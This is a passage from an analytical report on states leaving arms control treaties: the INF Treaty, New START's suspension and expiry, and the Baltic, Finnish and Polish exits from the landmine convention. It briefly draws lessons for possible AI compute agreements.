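In March 2019 defence officials estimated that the cruise missile could be deployed within 18 months and that a new ballistic missile, with a range of 3,000 to 4,000 kilometres, would take at least five years (Arms Control Association, *U.S. to Test INF Treaty-Range Missiles*). Esper wanted to move faster in Asia, telling reporters the day after the exit, "I would prefer months", but he conceded that such things usually take longer (2LT, *U.S. Defense Secretary Wants To Deploy New Missiles In Asia*, 2019). The deployments did take longer, according to the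 dates in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025).

| Step | Date | Time since exit |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a ground-launched Tomahawk in California | 18 August 2019 | 16 days |
| Navy takes the Mk-70, an Mk-41 in a shipping container, to an exercise on the Danish island of Bornholm | September 2023 | 49 months |
| Army takes Typhon, a mobile Tomahawk launcher derived from the Mk-41, to the Philippines for exercises | April 2024 | 56 months |
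| Army takes its new hypersonic missile abroad for the first time, to Australia | July 2025 | 71 months |

It is doubtful that the Bornholm deployment was the first U.S. deployment of a launcher the INF Treaty would have banned. The Mk-70 can probably fire Tomahawks, but the military had not tried this by September 2025. Typhon's arrival in the Philippines is a better candidate, although the Army must have had working launchers at home before then.

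Breakout time was therefore 16 days if measured to the test that showed the missile worked from land, or more than four years if measured to a usable force. A usable force needed many launchers, trained crews and a country willing to host them, because these missiles cannot reach Russia or China from most American territory. In August 2019 Australia's prime minister said that basing the missiles was "not being considered", and South Korea said that it had no plans to discuss it. The House of Representatives voted that year to cut the missiles' funding. Politics probably accounts for some of the four years, though nobody can say how much.

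Russia had six and a half months' warning of the American test, nearly all of it from the notice period, and more than five years' warning of the Philippine deployment. The United States had no formal notice of the 9M729, though it saw the early tests eight years before Russia deployed the missile. It spent about three of those years working out whether the tests were illegal.

### Russia's violation or China's missiles

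The United States gave Russia's violation as its official reason for leaving, and the evidence for the violation is substantial. Two administrations from different parties found Russia in violation, as did the NATO allies, several of whom wanted to keep the treaty. The White House counted more than 30 meetings with Russia over nearly six years. Trump objected to being "unilaterally bound" by a treaty that Russia ignored.

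But the violation had not been enough to make the United States leave earlier. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage. That December the administration chose to stay in, begin research that the treaty allowed and put economic pressure on the firms that made the missile. When Trump reversed this policy ten months later, he cited China as well as Russia.

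China had never joined the treaty. Defense Secretary Mark Esper said the day after the exit that intermediate-range systems made up "80 percent plus" of China's missile inventory, so it should not be surprised that the United States wanted such missiles too (The Diplomat's *US Defense Secretary* (2019)). John Bolton, the national security adviser who took Trump's decision to Moscow, had argued before joining the administration that Russia's breach was an opportunity to leave and that the treaty did not limit China, North Korea or Iran. The Army sent its new launchers to the Philippines and Australia, within reach of China, before it sent any to Germany.

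Russia also resented that the treaty left other countries free to build the missiles it banned. In 2007 its defence minister told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year the two governments jointly proposed opening the treaty to every country with such missiles, but none joined. After the United States gave notice of withdrawal in 2019, China said it regretted the decision but again refused to take part. If Esper's figure was right, China would have had to give up most of its missiles to join, while the United States would have kept its air- and sea-launched ones. A two-party ban puts both parties at a greater disadvantage as other countries build what it forbids. Countries outside an AI compute cap would create the same problem.

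China's missiles would have been a legitimate ground for withdrawal, since the drafters of the 1963 clause had Chinese bombs in mind. The United States mentioned only Russia in its notice, which made sense because only a party's breach could justify suspension and because European allies would have found it harder to support a withdrawal aimed at Asia.

Russia's violation seems to have been a real reason for the US withdrawal, and China seems to explain why Washington chose to leave rather than respond in another way. If Russia had been the only concern, there would have been a good argument for staying. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, told Congress that Russia "so clearly wants out" that withdrawal would reward it, and that Russia alone should bear the political consequences of ending the treaty. The United States could have threatened Russia with sea- and air-launched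 missiles while remaining in the treaty.

Staying in a treaty despite a violation had worked before. In January 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of building a radar that violated the ABM Treaty, but the United States did not withdraw. The Soviet Union denied the charge, stopped construction in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and began dismantling the radar in 1990. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because the radar was a huge fixed structure that satellites could photograph and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West. By 2018 Russia had deployed a mobile missile whose range could not be seen in a photograph, and Putin showed no sign of giving it up.

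### Europe's reaction

The treaty mattered most to Europe, since the missiles it banned could hit European cities from Russia but could not reach the American mainland. The Trump administration seems to have consulted its allies very little before the October announcement, and they were dismayed. By February 2019 they backed the American position, and NATO declared that Russia bore "sole responsibility" for the treaty's end. Merkel also blamed Russia, but she told the Munich Security Conference that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty designed for Europe, "and we are left sitting there."

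NATO ruled out new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe that June. It did not rule out conventional ones, though Poland and others said all allies would have to approve any deployment. Governments were careful because they remembered October 1983, when about three million Europeans protested against the American missiles.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Germany became willing to host missiles that the treaty would have banned. In 2024 it agreed with the United States on deploying Typhon and the new hypersonic missile. In July 2025, while Washington was reviewing that agreement, the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said his government was interested in buying its own Typhon launchers.

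### Russia's moratorium

Putin responded to the American exit by promising not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there, and he invited the United States to make the same promise. NATO rejected the offer almost immediately because Russia had already deployed the 9M729, so a mutual freeze would have left Russia with several battalions and the United States with none.

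Putin improved the proposal in October 2020 by offering inspections in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to show that no 9M729 missiles were there. In return, he wanted inspections of the missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. This resembled the exchange the Americans had refused in Geneva. In the winter of 2021 to 2022 the United States said it was ready to discuss limits on the missiles and transparency measures, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine.

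In April 2024, as Typhon arrived in the Philippines, Russia warned that such deployments would end its moratorium. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing progress towards deploying American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region (TASS). The moratorium had little practical effect by then. Russia had used a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine in November 2024, and Putin said on 1 August 2025 that serial production had begun. Belarus was already preparing to host the missile.

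## New START: suspension and expiry

After the INF Treaty ended in 2019, New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia suspended it in February 2023, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Neither government gave notice of withdrawal.

### Limits, inspections and term

New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, capped their strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers with which each country could strike the other. From February 2018, each side could have no more than 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed.

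The counting rules left gaps. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the maximum load at 16 to 20. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, which TASS calls breakout potential because a country could deploy them fairly quickly.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year. On ten of them, inspectors went to a missile, submarine or air base, chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads but not hide their number. The other eight were for sites that held only undeployed weapons. The two governments also exchanged full databases twice a year and notified each other when they moved weapons. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and sent 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in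 the American Journal of International Law.

The treaty's ten-year term was due to end on 5 February 2021. President Trump left the decision on extension to his successor, and Biden and Putin agreed to the full five-year extension two days before the deadline. The Moscow Times reports that the treaty allowed only one extension. A second would have needed an amendment, ratified in the same way as the treaty itself. In the United States that takes 67 Senate votes, and New START had won only 71 in 2010. Either side could also withdraw on three months' notice under the usual supreme-interests clause.

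### Why Russia did not withdraw

The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, almost three years before the suspension. When the United States asked to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities under a clause on temporary exemptions, arguing that Western visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. American officials replied that the clause covered only specific problems at specific sites, and that Russian inspectors were free to come. In November Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission and then refused to reschedule it. The State Department reported in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty by blocking inspections and by refusing to hold the meeting.

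Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023 and stressed that Russia was not withdrawing. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the foreign ministry added that Russia could reverse the decision if the United States changed its conduct.

If Russia had instead given notice of withdrawal on 28 February 2023, when it formally notified the United States of the suspension, the treaty would have ended in late May and freed the United States too. That would probably have put Russia at a disadvantage, because the United States probably had more room to add warheads from storage. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, reported 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, while the United States had 1,419 on 662 in March 2023. Suspension let Russia keep inspectors out while the United States stayed within the treaty's limits.

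Suspension also gave Russia something to bargain with. Johnson's *Sealing Pandora's Box* (2025) quotes Heather Williams of CSIS, who thinks Russia probably tried, without success, to use the treaty as leverage against American support for Ukraine. A notice of withdrawal would have lost its bargaining value after three months.

### Was the suspension lawful?

According to VOA, the State Department considered Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid because the treaty has no provision for suspension. The lack of a provision doesn't by itself make a suspension invalid, since general treaty law permits suspension for a material breach or a fundamental change of circumstances even if the treaty doesn't mention it. Russia claimed both grounds. The United States suspended the INF Treaty in 2019, although that treaty had no suspension provision either.

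Russia based its changed-circumstances argument on the treaty's preamble, in which the two governments had committed themselves to mutual trust and "indivisible security", the idea that no state should make itself safer at another's expense. The foreign ministry argued that the parties would not have signed the treaty without these principles, and that the United States had abandoned them by seeking Russia's "strategic defeat".

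This argument fails the test of a radical change in the parties' obligations, because Russia still had to stay under the ceilings, send data and admit inspectors after it invaded Ukraine, just as before. Russia also promised to keep observing the ceilings, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that events had transformed its obligations. Trust cannot have been essential to the treaty either, since it provided for 18 inspections a year and Washington and Moscow had negotiated similar treaties as open enemies.

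A state also cannot rely on a change of circumstances that its own breach caused. This counts against Russia, because American support for Ukraine was a response to Russia's invasion. The rule covers only breaches of duties owed to the other party, so Russia could answer that the invasion breached a duty it owed to Ukraine, not the United States. But lawyers generally regard the ban on aggression as a duty owed to all states.

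The material-breach claim was more serious because it concerned the treaty's limits. The United States had modified 56 missile tubes on its Trident submarines and 41 B-52H bombers so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and had stopped counting them toward those limits. Russia considered the conversions inadequate. If Russia was right, the United States had 897 launchers and bombers in March 2023, above the limit of 800.

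But Russia had been complaining about the conversions since 2018 and still agreed to extend the treaty in 2021. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that knows of a breach and then agrees to keep the treaty in operation can no longer suspend it on that ground. Russia could also have pursued the complaint in the consultative commission, whose meeting it had just postponed. It also did not wait the Convention's usual three months after giving notice before it stopped complying. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported to Congress that Russia stopped sending all treaty data and notifications on the day it gave notice.

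### The American countermeasures

The United States responded with countermeasures instead of suspending the treaty itself. A countermeasure is a state's refusal to perform an obligation, which would normally be unlawful but is excused because it responds to another state's breach. It must be proportionate, reversible and intended to bring the other state back into compliance. Countermeasures leave the treaty in force, so the United States could continue to insist that Russia was bound by it.

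The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes four measures. The United States withheld its data update in March 2023. On 1 June it also stopped sharing flight data from missile tests, stopped sending treaty notifications, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It nevertheless published its own totals that May. Johnson considers the countermeasures arguably legal.

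| Obligation | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers | Promised to observe them | Promised to observe them |
| On-site inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Barred Russian inspectors from June 2023 |
| Full data exchange twice a year | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in March 2023 |
| Notice of changes in a weapon's location or status | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in June 2023 |
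| Notice of missile launches | Promised to continue | Continued under a 1988 agreement |

Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile. The limit of 1,550 warheads therefore depended on inspections more than the treaty's other two limits did. Johnson cites an early 2024 report in which the State Department admitted that the United States could not verify whether Russia was keeping to the warhead limit.

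### The expiry

On 22 September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The offer covered only these limits, not inspections. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States did not respond. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, explains that Washington did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was expanding its own, and would consider a new agreement only if China took part.

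Accepting would have had few short-term drawbacks for the United States, because the arrangement would have been voluntary and brief. Before Russia made the offer, Johnson had argued that the United States should observe the limits alone, even if Russia exceeded them, unless Russia gained a significant military advantage. He thought that American forces could deter both Russia and China within the limits, and that an arms race would be very expensive. Opponents could argue that the United States would have been restricting its forces while relying on Russian numbers it could not check, and that the limits did not account for China.

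It is unclear whether the two governments had an informal understanding. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast published two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal in which the governments would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Kommersant wrote that no tacit understanding existed. Any such deal would have run out in August. On 5 August Kommersant reported that the two sides were not in dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

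Each government blames the other. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) quotes Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, as saying in July that Washington had declared itself ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". He presumably meant its stored warheads. He was wrong to say that the American position prevented an extension, because the treaty no longer allowed one.

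Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* points out that China has little incentive to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov repeated in October that Russia wants future talks to take account of British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

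### Deployed warheads since the limits ended

Published estimates do not show a build-up after the treaty expired, but they would not reflect anything either side has deployed since the spring. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads in January 2026 and the United States about 1,770, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists gave the same Russian figure for March, a month after the treaty ended, according to Topwar.ru's *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году*.

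Russia's increase came earlier. Antena 3's *Rusia și-a crescut pentru al patrulea an consecutiv numărul bombelor nucleare* reports that SIPRI's estimate for Russia was 1,588 warheads in 2022 and rose every year after that, while the American figure stayed the same in the past year. The estimates are higher than the treaty's count partly because they include about 200 weapons at Russian bomber bases. But missiles alone account for 1,596 of the estimated Russian warheads, 892 on land and 704 on submarines, which is 46 over the limit Russia had promised to observe.

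Russia may therefore have exceeded the limit before it lapsed. The excess is too small to confirm, because outside researchers have to estimate how many warheads each missile carries, and American inspectors had not counted any since early 2020. SIPRI also blames the treaty's expiry for growing secrecy about nuclear arsenals, according to 24 Kanal's *Россия развернула рекордное с 2017 года количество ядерных боеголовок*.

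### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

Russia had previously suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990. The treaty capped tanks, other armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, and the parties destroyed tens of thousands of weapons under it. They agreed on an updated version in 1999, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova.

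The CFE Treaty had no end date and no suspension clause, but a party could withdraw on 150 days' notice. In July 2007 Putin announced that Russia would suspend the treaty after 150 days, the same notice period as for withdrawal. On 12 December Russia stopped sending data and admitting inspectors, and it no longer considered itself bound by the limits. The United States and its allies kept applying the treaty to Russia until November 2011, when they stopped giving it data. Russia gave notice of withdrawal in June 2023 and left on 7 November. The NATO members in the treaty announced the same day that they would suspend it.

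For almost sixteen years, Russia remained a party to the CFE Treaty without carrying it out, including when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Remaining a party had very few drawbacks for Russia. It used suspension to end inspections under both the CFE Treaty and New START without withdrawing. With New START, it also promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits, and the treaty's expiry settled its legal status after 35 months. Without an end date, New START might have stayed suspended for as long as the CFE Treaty did.

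### What a fixed end date does

A fixed-term treaty expires without either government giving notice or reasons, so the burden falls on the one that wants to keep the limits. The other government can let them end by not answering an offer to keep them, as the United States did in 2025.

New START might have ended even if it had had no expiry date. Trump had already withdrawn the United States from the INF and Open Skies treaties, and he could have cited China's nuclear build-up as an extraordinary event. But he would have had to announce and defend the decision, and Russia would have had three months to respond.

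An end date can also fall at a bad time. Biden had been president for 14 days when he agreed to the extension in 2021. The extended treaty then expired during the war in Ukraine, when neither side was ready to negotiate a replacement. Both governments had known the expiry date for five years, far longer than any notice period in an arms control treaty, but did not begin talks on a successor.

Earlier expiries were less damaging. The 1972 interim limits on missiles expired in 1977, and the first START treaty expired in 2009, fourteen months before New START took effect. Each time, the two governments informally promised to respect the old agreement, or at least its spirit, while they negotiated the next one. In 2026 they were not holding any negotiations that a voluntary freeze could support.

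Drafters can write a treaty so that the side that wants to continue it does not have to secure a renewal. The Washington Naval Treaty, for example, remained in force past its minimum term until a party gave notice to end it. A time-limited agreement on AI could work the same way, but some governments might sign only if the limits lapse unless they agree to renew them.

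## European states leave the landmine convention, 2025 to 2026

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Ottawa Convention on landmines between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the threat from neighbouring Russia, which had never joined it. No state had left the convention before. Ukraine was already at war with Russia, so a withdrawal could not take effect until the fighting ended. In July 2025 it declared a suspension instead, which the other parties rejected.

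### The ban and the exit article

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, and it can stay dangerous for years after a war. Article 1 of the convention commits each party "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines, or to help anyone else do so (*Convention of the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, 2018). Anti-tank mines remain legal. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article from Global Rift, reports that parties must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and may not attach reservations. According to the article, 94 countries have destroyed all their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total.

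The words "never under any circumstances" mean that a party may not lay mines even if its enemy does. Russia, China and the United States stayed out, so every government that joined accepted that it might have to fight an army that had mines while having none of its own.

Article 20 of the convention lets a party withdraw on six months' notice. It also requires "a full explanation of the reasons motivating this withdrawal", as quoted in *Ukraine Symposium*, a legal article reposted by Practice Source. A party engaged in an armed conflict when the six months run out stays bound until the conflict ends.

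The wartime rule applies to a state that is attacked as well as to an aggressor. If Russia had invaded Estonia in the fifth month of Estonia's notice period and the fighting had continued, Estonia would have had to fight without mines. A government that thinks it may need them therefore has to give notice at least six months before any war begins.

### Lithuania and cluster munitions

Lithuania had already left a similar treaty, the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions. These are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small explosives over a wide area, and the explosives that fail to detonate act much like landmines. The convention has the same six months' notice and wartime rule as the landmine convention. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 and on 6 March 2025 became the first state to leave. A master's thesis from the University of Tartu, Pihlak's *Relvastuskontrollilepingutest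 lahkumine rahvusvahelises õiguses* (2026), treats the two conventions together as humanitarian bans that states have begun to leave. Its hypothesis is that such exits are lawful, but that their growing number shows political strain on this body of law.

### Five notices in eight weeks

On 18 March 2025, twelve days after the cluster munitions exit took effect, Poland and the three Baltic states jointly announced that they planned to leave the landmine convention, according to Notes from Poland. Finland soon followed. Latvia's parliament was the first to vote for withdrawal, in mid-April (Counter-IED Report's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*). Lithuania's voted to leave in May, and Finland's did so by a large margin in June.

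| State | Joined | Notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The United Nations published the withdrawal notices of five states in 2025 (*Estonia*, *Latvia*, *Lithuania*, *Finland* and *Poland*). Four of the governments blamed Russia by name. Finland cited only a "deteriorated security policy situation" and its wish to have mines again. Its three-sentence statement may not be the "full explanation" that Article 20 requires, but the depositary circulated it like the others.

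Lithuania gave the most detail, arguing that mines would slow an invading army, strengthen other barriers and wear down enemy soldiers psychologically. It promised to fence, mark and record its minefields and to start clearing them as soon as the fighting stopped. Latvia claimed that no other weapon could replace what mines added to its defences. Estonia was more cautious, basing its decision on "the assumption" that mines "could have a considerable role" in stopping an invasion.

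Before its parliament voted, Poland told the other parties that "Effective disarmament cannot be one-sided." It later complained that hostile states might exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Disarmament was already one-sided when Poland ratified the convention in 2012, since Russia was not a party then either, but by 2025 a war with Russia had become more likely. Estonia and Latvia were more direct, writing that their security had deteriorated since they joined.

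That would have been a respectable argument even under the stricter supreme-interests clause, because Russia had invaded another neighbour and laid mines there on a huge scale. Critics mostly argued that leaving was unwise. In *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), Human Rights Watch argued that the withdrawals needlessly put civilians at risk. In *Statement by the 22MSP President*, Ichikawa (2025) expressed "deep regret" on behalf of Japan's presidency of the convention.

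Leaving as a group probably made the decision easier, since no government had to face the criticism alone and later ones could point to those that had already left. All five states faced the same threat, so some might have left anyway. But Russia had been at full-scale war with Ukraine for more than three years before any of them gave notice, and then all five did so within 54 days. Lithuania wrote that it had consulted its regional partners. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the convention. The Baltic states and Poland only had to persuade their allies to leave with them, whereas Japan in 1934 and the United States in 2001 had asked their rivals to do the same with other treaties and failed.

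### Ukraine's suspension

President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree in June 2025 to take Ukraine out of the convention. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025), the foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 had given it an "asymmetric advantage". The ministry said that nobody could have foreseen this when Ukraine joined, and that the ban now restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence under the United Nations Charter. It added that Russian aggression had also driven Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland towards withdrawal.

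Under the wartime rule, a withdrawal would have freed Ukraine from the convention only after the war ended. Parliament therefore backed a suspension until Russia's aggression had completely stopped. The motion won 299 votes, according to Bereziuk in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*. On 18 July Ukraine informed the United Nations that it had suspended the convention from the previous day "in accordance with" the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The one-sentence notice, published in *Ukraine* (2025), did not cite an article.

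Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, examined the possible grounds for suspension in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He accepts that a right to withdraw from a treaty implies a milder right to suspend it, but a suspension based on Article 20 would have to meet that article's conditions, so it too would have to wait for the end of the war. Ukraine cannot rely on material breach because Russia is not a party to the convention. Even if Russia were a party, the Vienna Convention does not allow states to respond to a breach by suspending the protections that humanitarian treaties give people.

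The remaining ground is a fundamental change of circumstances, which Kolb thinks Ukraine did invoke, although the depositary's notice does not show it. He takes the argument seriously, suggesting that Ukraine may have agreed to the ban on the unspoken condition that it would not have to fight a mine-laying enemy outside the convention. Whether Ukraine could have foreseen such a war does not matter, because the rule excludes only changes that the parties actually foresaw. But he points out that no international tribunal has accepted this ground since the Vienna Convention took effect, and he considers its application here "quite uncertain".

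The argument that war releases Ukraine from the convention looks weak. A ban on using mines matters mainly in war, and its drafters foresaw that a party at war would want to escape it, so they included a rule in Article 20 to prevent that. Ukraine's obligations are the same in 2025 as they were when it became a party in 2006, although keeping them has become far more dangerous. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence but does not release it from the rules on weapons.

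Ukraine also skipped the procedure for suspending a treaty. *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, 2025) notes that Ukraine is a party to the Vienna Convention, which normally requires three months' notice and gives the other parties a chance to object.

Several parties objected to Ukraine's suspension of the convention. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) announced a formal objection in October. Switzerland later told the other parties that Ukraine's declaration had "no legal effect", while condemning Russia's invasion and use of mines. Five coalitions and 77 organisations signed SNHR's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Ukraine's Unlawful Suspension* (2025). The signatories worried more about the precedent than about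 Ukraine itself. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* warns that accepting a suspension would have opened "a back door" for states to drop their obligations in wartime. The parties met in December 2025 and concluded in their final report that the convention does not permit suspension. They called on Ukraine to keep working within it "as a State Party".

Ukraine has a point about fairness. Poland is at peace and may now make as many mines as it likes, while Ukraine, which is fighting an invasion, may not make any. But nearly every government at war claims to be defending itself, and a ban that lapsed whenever a government made that claim would protect very few civilians.

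The parties' conclusion does not seem to have changed Ukraine's conduct. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, found that Ukraine was using and producing anti-personnel mines, including some that it had 3D-printed or dropped from drones (The National, *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*, 2026).

### What the five have done since

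The *Monitor* lists none of the five as a recent user of mines. Two of them are preparing to produce mines on a large scale.

Poland had destroyed its stockpile of 16,957 mines by April 2016, according to *Poland*, a page on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website. (The same page dates Poland's exit to 1 February 2026, which must be a mistake because it is less than six months after Poland gave notice.) Poland now plans to buy almost 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers, more than 800 times as many as it destroyed. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the *Monitor*'s estimate that production could begin "as early as the end of 2026", which would be about ten months after Poland left and sixteen months after it gave notice.

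Poland told the United Nations in 1995 that it had stopped making anti-personnel mines in the mid-1980s, but the state-owned company Belma still supplies its army with other types of mine. Belma's chief executive said in December 2025 that the Baltic states were interested in buying from it and that exports to Ukraine were possible (The Independent's *Poland ready to lay mines for 'East Shield' amid Russian threat*). Poland could lawfully export anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, but Ukraine may not acquire them because it is a party to the convention.

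The Polish government wants to keep the mines in storage. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said in February 2026 the army would soon be able to mine the eastern border within 48 hours. Deputy defence minister Paweł Zalewski said it would do so only "when there is a realistic threat of Russian aggression" (The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*).

Finland is moving more slowly. Its Ministry for Foreign Affairs wrote in *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that leaving made it possible to "start planning" for the return of mines. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the country was moving to restart domestic production, and the *Monitor* expects it to begin making one million mines in 2028, about two years after it left. As of 2021, Finland still had 15,851 mines that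 the convention had let it keep for training in mine clearance. As of July 2025, Lithuania also planned to make mines, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Latvia destroyed its last stocks in 2010 and would have to buy or make new mines.

Mines are simple weapons, and Ukraine has 3D-printed them during the war. The delays in Poland and Finland therefore probably come more from contracts, budgets and the size of the orders than from lost know-how. In an emergency, both countries could presumably have some mines much sooner than the official schedules suggest. Once Poland has its stockpile, a decision to lay mines would take effect in two days.

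### The parties that stayed

No state other than the five has left the convention. Three states have joined, so it now has 162 parties (Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026)). One of them, Lebanon, joined during a conflict. Croatia announced in March 2026 that it had cleared its last known minefield.

The *Monitor* mentions unconfirmed reports of new mine use on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both of which are parties. Parties and others declared less land safe in 2025 than in 2024. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than the year before. The exits had little to do with the increase, which came mainly from Myanmar and Syria, which never joined. The first three withdrawals took effect only in the last days of 2025.

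The exits create a practical problem for allies that remain in the convention. Canadian troops are stationed in Latvia and German troops in Lithuania, and because Canada and Germany are still parties, their soldiers may not help a host army lay anti-personnel mines. Pihlak devotes a section to whether such cooperation is lawful. The question had little practical importance while nearly all of NATO's eastern members belonged to the convention, but commanders will have to settle it before Poland or its neighbours lay any mines.

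## How the exits compare, and how rare exit is

The six cases ran under different exit rules, and the states involved moved at very different speeds.

| Exit | Notice required | Reason given | From notice to first forbidden act | Reaction of other parties | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty, 1934 | Two years | None required; Japan objected to the unequal ratio | 34 months (Yamato's keel) | Regret, then a weaker treaty without Japan | No |
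| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993 and 2003 | Three months | American military threats, biased inspectors | None, as inspectors already suspected violations | Security Council asked it to reconsider in 1993 and expressed concern in 2003 | Suspended its 1993 notice; no return since 2003 |
| United States, ABM Treaty, 2001 | Six months | Spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction | 10 months (ship's radar tracks a long-range target) | Russia called it a mistake and dropped START II | No |
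| United States, INF Treaty, 2019 | Six months | Russia's 9M729 missile | 6½ months (flight test) | Russia suspended the treaty too; NATO blamed Russia | No |
| Russia, New START, 2023 | Three months to withdraw, but Russia suspended instead | American hostility, inadequate weapon conversions | Same day (stopped sending data) | United States called the suspension invalid and took countermeasures | No; the treaty expired in 2026 |
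| Five European states, landmine convention, 2025 | Six months | Worsening security, which four blamed on Russia | None reported; Polish production expected after about 16 months | Regret and criticism | No |

Each of these governments had a rival in mind when it left, and none has returned. The other parties could do little to stop them from leaving. They came closest in 1993, when talks with the United States persuaded North Korea to put off its exit for nearly a decade.

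Japan and the United States waited until their obligations had ended before they built or tested weapons the treaties had banned. How soon they acted depended mostly on how far along their engineers were. Japan took ten months, and the United States took four months after leaving the ABM Treaty and sixteen days after leaving the INF Treaty.

A state can refuse inspectors without any engineering work. North Korea and Russia both refused them before announcing a withdrawal or suspension, so the other parties lost much of their ability to monitor the weapons before they received any formal warning.

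### Counting withdrawals

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded in those years, 191, or 3.5%, had lost at least one party. Helfer found that since 1975 a state had left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days, although legal scholars had assumed that exit was extraordinary. The rate of exit relative to the growing total of ratifications had stayed level or fallen slightly.

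States have left older treaties more often. At least one party had left 37 (14%) of the 265 treaties concluded from 1945 to 1949, and the share falls for later treaties. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a shelf life, but part of the explanation must be that older treaties have had more years for a party to leave.

Of the six cases, only North Korea's could appear in Helfer's count. He excluded bilateral treaties such as the ABM Treaty, partly because the United Nations' records of them are less complete. He also excluded treaties without an exit clause, and notices that a state revoked before they took effect. Japan gave notice too early to be counted, the INF and landmine exits came after 2004, and Russia never gave notice under New START.

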